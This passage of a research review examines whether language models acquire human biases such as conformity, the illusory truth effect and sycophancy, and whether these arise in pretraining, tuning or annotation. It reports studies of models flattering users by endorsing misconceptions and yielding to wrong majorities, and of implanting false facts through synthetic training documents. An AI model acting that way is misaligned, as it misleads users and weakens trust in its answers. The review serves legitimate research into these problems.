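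Models given a false fact in a prompt used it in related tasks about as readily as models trained on it, but they held to it much less firmly and often dropped it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, whereas models trained on 10,000 documents about the fact presented it as their own knowledge.

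Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model to accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. After training on 10,000 such facts, it answered 86% of simple questions about new facts as if they were its own knowledge, up from 9% before training. When a user questioned its answer twice, it still gave up the facts more easily than models trained on those facts directly.

### Is this an illusory truth effect?

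An illusory truth effect requires belief to rise without new evidence, but most of these designs add evidence. The documents Slocum and colleagues used repeat that cakes bake at 450°F, but they also cite experts, give reasons and describe consequences. A person who read 40,000 such documents and believed them would be misinformed, but not necessarily biased. Churina and colleagues removed true statements as they added false ones, so their results can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having fewer true statements. They describe the comparison with illusory truth as "purely as motivation, not equivalence".

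Frequency is also a reasonable guide to truth in many cases. Suppose 40 of 100 independent writers answer a question correctly, and the other 60 are spread evenly over 12 wrong answers. Each wrong answer then appears five times, so the most common answer is the right one. Frequency fails as a guide when the writers share a misconception or copy one another. It can also fail when the facts change. Under the hypothesis in *DYNAMICQA* (2024), changing facts leave several competing answers in a model, and the most frequent of these may be out of date.

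The closest evidence for a pure repetition effect comes from two side experiments in Slocum and colleagues' appendix. In the first, they fine-tuned a model by adjusting a much smaller set of added weights than usual. One pass through the 40,000 documents implanted the false facts poorly, but ten passes implanted them well. In the second, they kept the amount of training fixed and used fewer documents. Cutting the number of documents substantially didn't weaken the model's belief in plausible facts, but for one glaring falsehood, cutting it to 2,000, each seen about 20 times, lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

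Extra passes through the same text contain no new evidence, so a rise in belief is at least a repetition effect. A simpler explanation than bias is that the model needed more than one pass to learn what the documents said. People in the human experiments can understand a statement the first time they read it, and repetition still makes it seem truer. To match those experiments more closely, researchers could train copies of a model on statements without supporting arguments, repeating some of them 1, 9 or 27 times while keeping total training the same. They could then ask the models to rate the statements for interest as well as truth, to rule out a mere exposure effect.

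Warnings had less effect on the models than they have on people. In Ye and colleagues' review, marking a statement as false when people first encountered it reversed the effect of repetition. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in the glaring falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, even though the model, when asked, could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy. Implanting failed for every kind of false fact only when the researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true.

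## Do the biases come from pretraining or from later tuning?

A model could learn to follow majorities during pretraining, during later instruction tuning and preference training, or during both. Base models, which have had only pretraining, already give up correct answers when a group agrees on a wrong one, and tuning usually makes them do so less. But tuning has strengthened several other human-like biases, and the experiment that came closest to tracing the bandwagon effect to one stage produced scores too noisy for a firm conclusion. None of these experiments tested the illusory truth effect.

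### Biases that grew after tuning

Suspicion fell on tuning when Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases that psychologists have found in people:

- Decoy effect: an option becomes more popular when someone adds a third option that is clearly worse than it.
- Certainty effect: people prefer a sure gain to a gamble that is worth more on average, such as a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000.
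- Belief bias: people accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable.

Each test has a control version. For the certainty effect, the control divides both chances by four, so the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Someone with consistent preferences would choose the same prize both times. The bias score is how often a model picks the option the bias favours in the test, minus how often it picks that option in the control. If it does so 90% of the time in the test and 70% in the control, the score is 0.20.

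| Bias | GPT-3 base | text-davinci-003 | T5 base | Flan-T5 | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, favouring the dearer option | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, favouring the cheaper option | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
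| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned model scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although two of the increases were too small to be reliable. The exception was Flan-T5, which almost always chose the more expensive product even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise its score. Text-davinci-003, which had the highest certainty and invalid-argument scores, is also the model in which Griffin and colleagues found an illusory truth effect.

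But a score near zero doesn't prove that a base model is free of bias. In the decoy tests, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, so its choices couldn't reveal a human bias about the products. Mistral provides more direct evidence. When Itzhak and colleagues added a few unrelated choices to the prompt to demonstrate the format, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. In this case, tuning may only have made an existing bias visible. The other base models' scores stayed low with examples, and the researchers left the origin of the biases open.

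Tuning doesn't strengthen every bias. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

### Conformity before and after tuning

Tuning reduced conformity in all four model families for which Zhu and colleagues tested both base and tuned versions. The drop was large in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and small in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions already conformed little. Tuning also made Llama 3 less sycophantic. On trivia questions it could answer, the base version adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user 63.2% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the tuned version.

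Each version faced only the questions it had answered correctly alone, so the base and tuned versions were not tested on quite the same questions. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) removed this difference by keeping only questions that both versions answered alone with a probability above 80%. It then showed each version arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, across four model families and three kinds of pressure, the base version switched to the wrong answer at least as often as the tuned one.

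The largest reported drop was in Qwen. When the prompt presented the arguments as the model's own earlier messages, the base version gave in on 92.0% of questions and the tuned version on 37.9%. When the prompt attributed the same arguments to three named models, both versions gave in on only 4.8%. The tuned version gave in more often than the base version in only two cases, both in Mistral.

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that training on human feedback isn't the main cause of conformity. Their results show that it isn't necessary, since base models conform without it. The results don't rule out a contribution from tuning, and those for Mistral suggest that it sometimes can contribute.

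### Why tuning can strengthen one bias and weaken another

A model can resist a wrong majority because the majority has little influence on it, or because it was very sure of the right answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the two separately in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights. Each question had one true and one false answer, and the researchers calculated how strongly a model favoured the true one:

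margin = log P(true) − log P(false)

A cue lowers the margin (the log-odds of the true answer), and the model switches when the margin falls below zero. Suppose a base model gives the true answer a probability of 80%, which is a margin of 1.39. A majority cue that lowers the margin by 2 brings it to −0.61, and the model switches. If tuning raises the starting margin to 4, the same cue lowers it to 2, and the model still gives the true answer a probability of 88%.

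On questions that both versions answered correctly without a cue, tuning increased the margin by a median of 10.75. Cues also shifted the tuned models' margins more, by a median of 2.67, but this was less than the increase from tuning, so the share of answers that switched fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. Relative to how widely each model's margins varied, tuned models were about as sensitive to cues as base models. Tuning therefore seems to have made the models more confident in correct answers without making them less responsive to what others think.

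One of the 13 prompt additions in the study reported a majority opinion. Averaged over all 56 models, models switched 21% of their answers after seeing it, compared with 46% for a single person's testimonial and 55% for an expert's argument. De Marez and colleagues don't report the majority results separately for base and tuned models. For these three cues together, tuning reduced switching by 6.3 percentage points, but this average might not hold for a different set of models.

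The effect of tuning also depended on model size. In 17 of 23 pairs, the tuned version was more robust against whichever cue affected it most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion weights or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. When tuning made a model with fewer than 7 billion weights less robust, the share of switched answers rose by a median of 42 percentage points.

These results help explain how tuning can reduce conformity while strengthening the decoy and certainty effects. Neither of those effects involves a true answer, so greater confidence in the truth does not reduce them. A tuned model may also be better at comparing prices, qualities and probabilities, which makes its choice easier to influence with a decoy or a sure gain.

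Random guessing also affects the scores differently. A model that doesn't understand the questions and guesses at random has a certainty score of zero, because it guesses in the control as well. In a conformity test, it would sometimes pick the group's answer by chance and seem to conform. Better understanding of the questions could therefore raise the certainty score and lower the conformity score, even if the model's underlying tendencies stayed the same.

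### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show whether the tuning data taught a bias or brought out a tendency from pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this by giving different base models the same tuning data. They used two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks with single answers.

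The two models were a useful pair because tuning changed some of their biases in opposite directions. For example, the belief-bias score for valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5. OLMo's decrease is also a counterexample to the pattern in *Instructed to Bias*.

The researchers first tuned each model on its original data three times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. Bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions. Averaged over the three seeds, the scores for the 32 biases correlated with those of the original tuned model at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Roughly a third of the biases didn't match the original model even by a fairly lenient standard.

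They then swapped the data, which they call cross-tuning, by tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. If the tuning data determines the biases, models tuned on Flan should resemble each other whichever base they started from, but if pretraining does, all the OLMo models should.

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues represented each model as a bias vector, a list of its 32 scores. Thirty of the biases came from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, including the bandwagon effect. Two models with similar lists are a short distance apart. The researchers grouped the models by base model and then by tuning data, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. For one model, the score is:

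s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The overall score is the average over all the models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Models and bias vector | Grouped by base model | Grouped by tuning data | Grouped at random |
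|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model gave the higher score every time. An algorithm that grouped the models using only their scenario scores also separated OLMo from T5, with two mistakes. The last row shows a replication with six models that other developers built from Llama 2 and Mistral, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations.

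### How far the cross-tuning result goes

The base model mattered more than the tuning data, but it didn't matter much. In the first row of the table, when models were grouped by base model, the average distance was 1.183 within groups and 1.327 between groups, so models were about 11% closer to those with the same base. When they were grouped by tuning data, they were about 4% closer to those in the same group.

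The main experiment also had only two base models, OLMo and T5. Using three seeds for each combination makes the results for these two more reliable, but it provides no evidence about other base models. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data. T5 has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer, while OLMo uses one network for both. A difference in their results could therefore come from anything settled before tuning, not only the pretraining text.

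The tuning method may also have favoured the conclusion that the biases come from pretraining. To save money, the researchers used low-rank updates, which adjust a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Tuning all the weights on more examples might have changed the biases more.

The Llama 2 and Mistral replication addresses some of these objections, since these two models are much more alike in design and their developers tuned all the weights. But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so grouping them by base model would come out best one time in ten even if the base model made no difference.

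"Planted in pretraining" is stronger than the evidence supports. The base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on the certainty effect and belief bias, between −0.03 and 0.09. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that base models have latent biases that tuning brings out. But the two base models may instead respond differently to tuning without having the biases beforehand.

The bandwagon effect scores in the paper's appendix don't show the overall pattern. A score is positive when a model follows the majority.

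| Base model | Tuning data | Score with each seed | Average | Original tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 | 0.12 | — |
| T5 | Flan | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 | 0.15 | — |

On the bandwagon effect, the six OLMo models average 0.10 and the six T5 models 0.08. Grouped by tuning data, the models average 0.12 for Tulu-2 and 0.06 for Flan. Both gaps are smaller than 0.088, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful difference, and much smaller than the gaps between seeds. Changing only the seed moved one model from −0.02 to 0.27. The researchers' own T5 models tuned on Flan also didn't reproduce the original Flan-T5's score of 0.25. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pretraining or tuning matters more for the bandwagon effect. The illusory truth effect isn't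 among the 32 biases tested.

### Following a bias through the stages of training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points in its training. Researchers can use these to see when a bias appears. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more than 780 checkpoints to see when social stereotypes appear. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to a matching sentence with the opposite meaning.

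In OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion weights, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed fairly stable overall, including through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The model's preferences also tended to match which words appeared together in its pretraining text. This is only an analogy for the two effects, and because a stereotype of this kind is an association between words, it is more like a claim repeated in training than a tendency to follow whatever majority a prompt mentions.

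Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models with the same design but different pretraining data. The general pattern of stereotypes was similar across the models, though scores for particular types varied. If other biases behave the same way, differences in pretraining text may not be the main reason OLMo and T5 differed in the cross-tuning experiment.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied hints that are closer to a majority cue, although none of them reported a majority. They added hints toward a wrong option to multiple-choice questions, such as a guess by the user, an irrelevant fact about the option, or an invented earlier answer from the model. In three tuned models, resetting eight attention heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hints had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

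These heads seem to exist before tuning. When the researchers copied some of the base model's weights for the heads into a tuned model, the tuned model followed hints about as often as before. If tuning had created this behaviour by changing those weights, restoring the base model's values should have reduced it.

Prompt format can make tuning seem to contribute more to the biases than it does. When the prompt was laid out as a chat, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly, so they had few correct answers to change in response to a hint. In that format, tuning appeared to make four models follow hints more. In plain text, which both the base and tuned versions could handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Tuning reliably reduced hint-following in four of the six models when the prompt was in plain text.

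Very little tuning is enough to make a model follow hints in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a hint. The resulting model followed hints at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Removing biased examples from the tuning data may therefore not prevent this behaviour.

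The researchers also followed the behaviour through the later stages of training in two families of open models, Tulu-3 and OLMo 2. Developers trained these models on preference data, then used reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. During reinforcement learning, hints became more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those increases were reliable. The exception involved a model with 70 billion weights, which this stage had barely changed. Raters who like agreement can't have directly caused these increases, because the rewards came from a program.

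To find out what had changed, the researchers swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. When the hint was a user's guess, the swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. In Tulu-3, swapping random sets of layers at first worked nearly as well, but those sets had included a layer with one of the important heads. New random sets that avoided such layers had little effect.

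The increase was modest. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model, for example, reinforcement learning added 5 percentage points to the hints' average effect on the probability of the wrong answer in the main question set. Meta's own tuned version of the same pretrained Llama base was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than the final Tulu-3 model. The choice of tuning recipe can therefore matter more than the reinforcement learning stage alone.

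## Do annotators' shortcuts pass into models?

Annotators write or rate many of the examples that developers use to train models after pretraining. There is strong evidence that annotators take mental shortcuts, and a model trained on their work might pick up their biases. Some of the patterns that annotators leave in the data do affect models, but none of the main studies on the subject traces a bandwagon effect or an illusory truth effect in a language model back to its annotators.

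For annotators to be the source, four things have to be true:

1. Annotators use mental shortcuts. The evidence for this is strong.
2. Their shortcuts leave regular patterns in the data, not just scattered mistakes. The evidence is good, but it comes from a few kinds of task.
3. Models trained on the data learn these patterns. The evidence is mixed.
4. What the models learn makes them follow majorities or believe repeated claims. None of the studies tested this.

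### Annotators who can see earlier votes

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tested the bandwagon effect among Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read a topic and a document, then marked the document as relevant or not. When workers couldn't see anyone else's votes, they matched expert labels about 80% of the time.

Eickhoff then showed workers an invented count beside each choice, supposedly the number of ten earlier workers who had picked it. The more workers had supposedly called a document relevant, the more often the next worker called it relevant, whether or not it was. Counts from four to six had little effect, and high counts had a somewhat stronger effect than low ones.

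Showing workers others' real votes also reduced accuracy, from 80% to 76%, apparently because later workers followed early mistakes. In a larger comparison with 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, accuracy was 69% with the votes visible and 79% without them. The loss varied from 1 to 22 percentage points across the nine sets of topics.

Other experiments with people found similar results. Human raters in CoBBLEr responded to an invented majority, though less than their raw score suggests. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) describes an experiment modelled on a question-and-answer site. People favoured answers near the top of a list, and more so when those answers seemed popular. Popularity alone had only a weak effect.

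Eickhoff also trained two rankers, programs that sort documents by relevance, on the workers' labels. The table shows their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the rankers placed relevant documents nearer the top.

| Documents | LambdaMART, votes hidden | LambdaMART, votes visible | Neural ranker, votes hidden | Neural ranker, votes visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
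| Medical articles | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| News | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Visible votes lowered the score in all six comparisons, and five of the drops were reliable. The neural ranker even did worse than a standard formula that needs no training. Of these studies, this one comes closest to tracing the bandwagon effect from annotators into a trained system, but it shows only that the system got worse. The rankers never received the votes, so they couldn't have learned to follow votes, and wrong labels from any source would have lowered their scores. Developers can prevent this particular problem by hiding the votes from annotators.

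### Signs of low effort in reading questions

Annotators take shortcuts when they work alone, too. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, collected 1,225 multiple-choice questions from 73 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article and wrote a hard question about it with four options, while software logged the worker's time and keystrokes. The researchers looked for signs of three shortcuts that psychologists have described:

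- Satisficing, or settling for something good enough: the worker spends little time or writes little.
- Availability, or using what comes to mind most easily: the worker lists the correct answer first, or takes it from the first or last sentence of the passage.
- Representativeness, or relying on similarity: the worker reuses the same wording in different questions, or copies phrases from the passage.

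They averaged each sign over all of a worker's questions and combined the signs into an overall score. If the six signs were unrelated, about 82% of workers would be in the top quarter for at least one sign, and about 4% for at least four. The actual figures were 68% and 14%, so the signs tended to occur in the same people.

Some workers may be fast without being careless, so the researchers compared the signs of shortcuts with scores on cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the 59 workers who had written at least five questions, 49 took the tests. The signs correlated moderately with the test scores, and the overall shortcut score correlated most strongly.

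The shortcuts also made questions easier to answer without understanding them. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, but a model that never saw the passage reached 42%, and one that never saw the question reached 59%. These models did better on questions from the workers with the most signs of shortcuts, especially signs of availability and representativeness. Malaviya and colleagues trained the models on earlier datasets, so the patterns that helped them can't be specific to these 73 workers. The result also held for 1,982 questions from another project, except for the sign based on first and last sentences.

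The researchers trained models on questions from the third of workers with the most signs of shortcuts, then tested them on the other workers' questions. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Sign used to choose the workers | Most signs of shortcuts | Random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Little time spent | 84.3 | 87.4 |
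| Little effort in writing | 85.1 | 88.6 |
| Correct answer listed first | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Answer from first or last sentence | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| Similar wording across questions | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| Copying from the passage | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| All signs combined | 83.4 | 86.9 |

Accuracy was lower in six of the seven rows, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. But the two groups of models had different test questions. Models trained on shortcut-heavy questions were tested on questions written by more careful workers, which more often required combining several sentences. Some of the drop may therefore come from a harder test rather than worse training. Testing both groups on the same questions would settle this.

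Malaviya and colleagues couldn't predict when a worker would take shortcuts. Passage length, the number of names in the passage, and the number of questions the worker had already written all had correlations close to zero with signs of shortcuts. Fatigue therefore doesn't seem to explain much in this task, and a developer who wants to find data with many shortcuts would have to look at what each worker produced.

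### Confident answers and agreeable answers

Developers also pay people to rate answers, and raters have their own shortcuts because checking a fact takes more work than noticing a confident tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts and another group rate their overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

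The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. In cautious texts, they reported more factual errors than in texts written without a special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious tone seems to have made correct statements look doubtful.

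Assertiveness had a 0.68 correlation with the quality rating, though this could be partly because better answers sound more assertive. The evidence that models learn annotators' preference for assertive answers is weak. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

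Mistaking confidence for accuracy is similar to the illusory truth effect, in which people mistake the ease of processing a repeated statement for truth, but nothing in this experiment was repeated. Rewarding agreement with the user resembles the bandwagon effect but isn't a case of it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the workers' choices from these comparisons.

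With the other features held equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers. In a separate test, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and one that explained why the misconception was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to spot.

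Developers often train a preference model to predict raters' choices, then use it to score answers during later training. The one used for Claude 2 learned from both human and AI judgments. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and some kinds of sycophancy increased during it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that raters' preferences are part of the cause, and that pretraining and earlier tuning probably contribute too.

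A newer analysis weakens the case for blaming raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade how far each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with a claim by the user. The table shows the percentage of cases in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

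| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

Much of the gap is harmless, because answers should agree with users who are right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on the raters and their task.

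Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that a grader's leanings can pass into a model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, using another model as the grader, and had the grader either emphasise or suppress values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the grader emphasised these values than when it suppressed them. The experiment was controlled, but the grader wasn't human. The researchers had also picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

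### A preference for familiar text

The claim that comes closest to the illusory truth effect is that raters prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They represent a rater's score for an answer as:

score = true quality + α × log P(answer) + noise

P(answer) is the probability a base model gives to the answer, and it serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

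To separate typicality from quality, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07.

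An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had odds of winning of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, depending on the base model. That is a chance of about 59%, compared with 50% when the two answers were equally typical. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical.

This effect is substantial, but the pairs were matched only for correctness. Answers that are clearer, better organised or more complete may also be more predictable. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four other datasets, where raters preferred the more probable answer in 54% to 62% of pairs, but they couldn't control for correctness there. One of these datasets used preferences from GPT-4 and another mixed different kinds of source, so not all of this evidence reflects human preferences.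 The researchers cite processing fluency and the mere exposure effect as likely causes, but they didn't measure how easy or familiar the raters found the text.

They also derive how such a bias would change a model. If preference training works perfectly, the tuned model's probabilities follow this rule:

P(answer after tuning) ∝ P(answer before tuning)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

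Here β controls how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from the base model. Suppose a base model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If γ is 3, the tuned model tells the more common joke 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 77% of the time. (The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because the researchers fitted it to average probabilities per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

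A preference for typical text could therefore make common answers even more common. It might also make a model more likely to repeat a myth that was common in its pretraining text, if raters couldn't tell the myth from the truth. But that wouldn't necessarily make the model more likely to rate a new claim as true after seeing it twice.

### Predictable writers, but not predictable judges

If tuning passes on a preference for familiar text, tuned models should show that preference when they judge other models' writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with about 7 billion weights. A checkpoint from each stage of training wrote very short stories, then judged pairs of stories by the other family.

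Tuning made the writing more predictable. The other family's base model was used to calculate the average surprise per token. Tuned OLMo-2 models wrote stories that were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising than the base model's, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%.

Almost all of that drop came with instruction tuning, before any preference training. OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising after instruction tuning and 7.0% less after preference training. This makes it less likely that raters' preferences were the main cause, at least in these two families. Preference training did have an effect by another measure, since the stories written after it were even more familiar to each family's final model.

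Tuning hardly changed the judges. When they were asked which story was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable one rose by as much as 1 percentage point. With only ten prompts, the true increase could be larger, but the researchers estimated that it was at most 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, by about 2.5 points for an average pair. These results would be compatible with the finding that some judges favour predictable text, if those judges acquired the preference in pretraining.

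Tuning affected other habits more. When judges were asked which story was more *creative*, longer stories gained a bigger advantage, and judges in both families became more influenced by which story came first. One Zephyr judge chose a scrambled copy over the original story 87% of the time.

Nik Khah and Bahreini acknowledge a weakness in the experiment. Each pair contained stories from two different stages of training, so a judge that preferred later-stage writing for other reasons would seem to prefer predictability. They tried to fix this by making pairs from a single model that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories often contained contradictions. When the two researchers read eight such pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is tiny, but the result supports the objection to typicality bias that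 people may prefer typical text partly because it makes more sense.

The experiment didn't vary who wrote or rated the tuning data, so neither family's result can show what human annotators contributed. It also tested taste in fiction, and a judge with no preference for predictable stories might still rate a repeated claim as truer.

### From biased labels to a biased model

A model trained on labels affected by annotators' bias may not acquire the same bias. Suppose annotators choose answer A because they see that nine of ten colleagues preferred it. If the training data include the question, the two answers and the final choice but not the colleagues' votes, the model learns to write answers like A, but it can't learn from these data to follow a majority.

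The illusory truth effect has the same problem. An annotator who reads a false claim six times in one shift may start to believe it and reward answers that include it. The model would then learn that claim, but not a general tendency to accept claims repeated in its context. It would learn to follow majorities or trust repetition only if its training text contained the majority cue or the repeated claim, and raters preferred answers that went along with it.

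Annotators also can't be the only source of conformity, since base models conform before any tuning. The cross-tuning experiment was too noisy to show what tuning data adds to the bandwagon effect.

A direct test for the bandwagon effect could work like this:

1. Researchers write several thousand questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They add a sentence to each prompt saying which answer most people prefer, and make the majority right half the time.
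2. They divide annotators into two groups at random. One group sees the sentence and the other doesn't, and both choose the better answer.
3. They check whether the annotators who saw the sentence sided with the majority more often. If not, there is no bias to pass on.
4. They train copies of one base model on each group's choices. Both sets of training prompts include the sentence.
5. They test the copies on new questions with a true majority claim, a false one and none.

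Because the training prompts are identical, a reliable difference between the two sets of copies would have to come from the annotators. Researchers would need many random seeds, since bandwagon scores varied so much between seeds in the cross-tuning experiment. They should also train some copies on artificial choices that always follow the majority. If even those copies didn't follow majorities on new questions, a null result for the human choices would be only weak evidence that annotators' shortcuts don't pass into models.

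For the illusory truth effect, the training prompts could repeat a claim several times, with one group of annotators seeing every repetition and the other seeing the claim only once. The test should include both claims from the training prompts and new ones. If repetition raised the model's truth ratings only for claims from training, the model would have learned something about those claims. If repetition also raised the ratings for new claims, and did so more in copies of the model trained on the choices of annotators who saw every repetition, the annotators would have passed on the bias itself.
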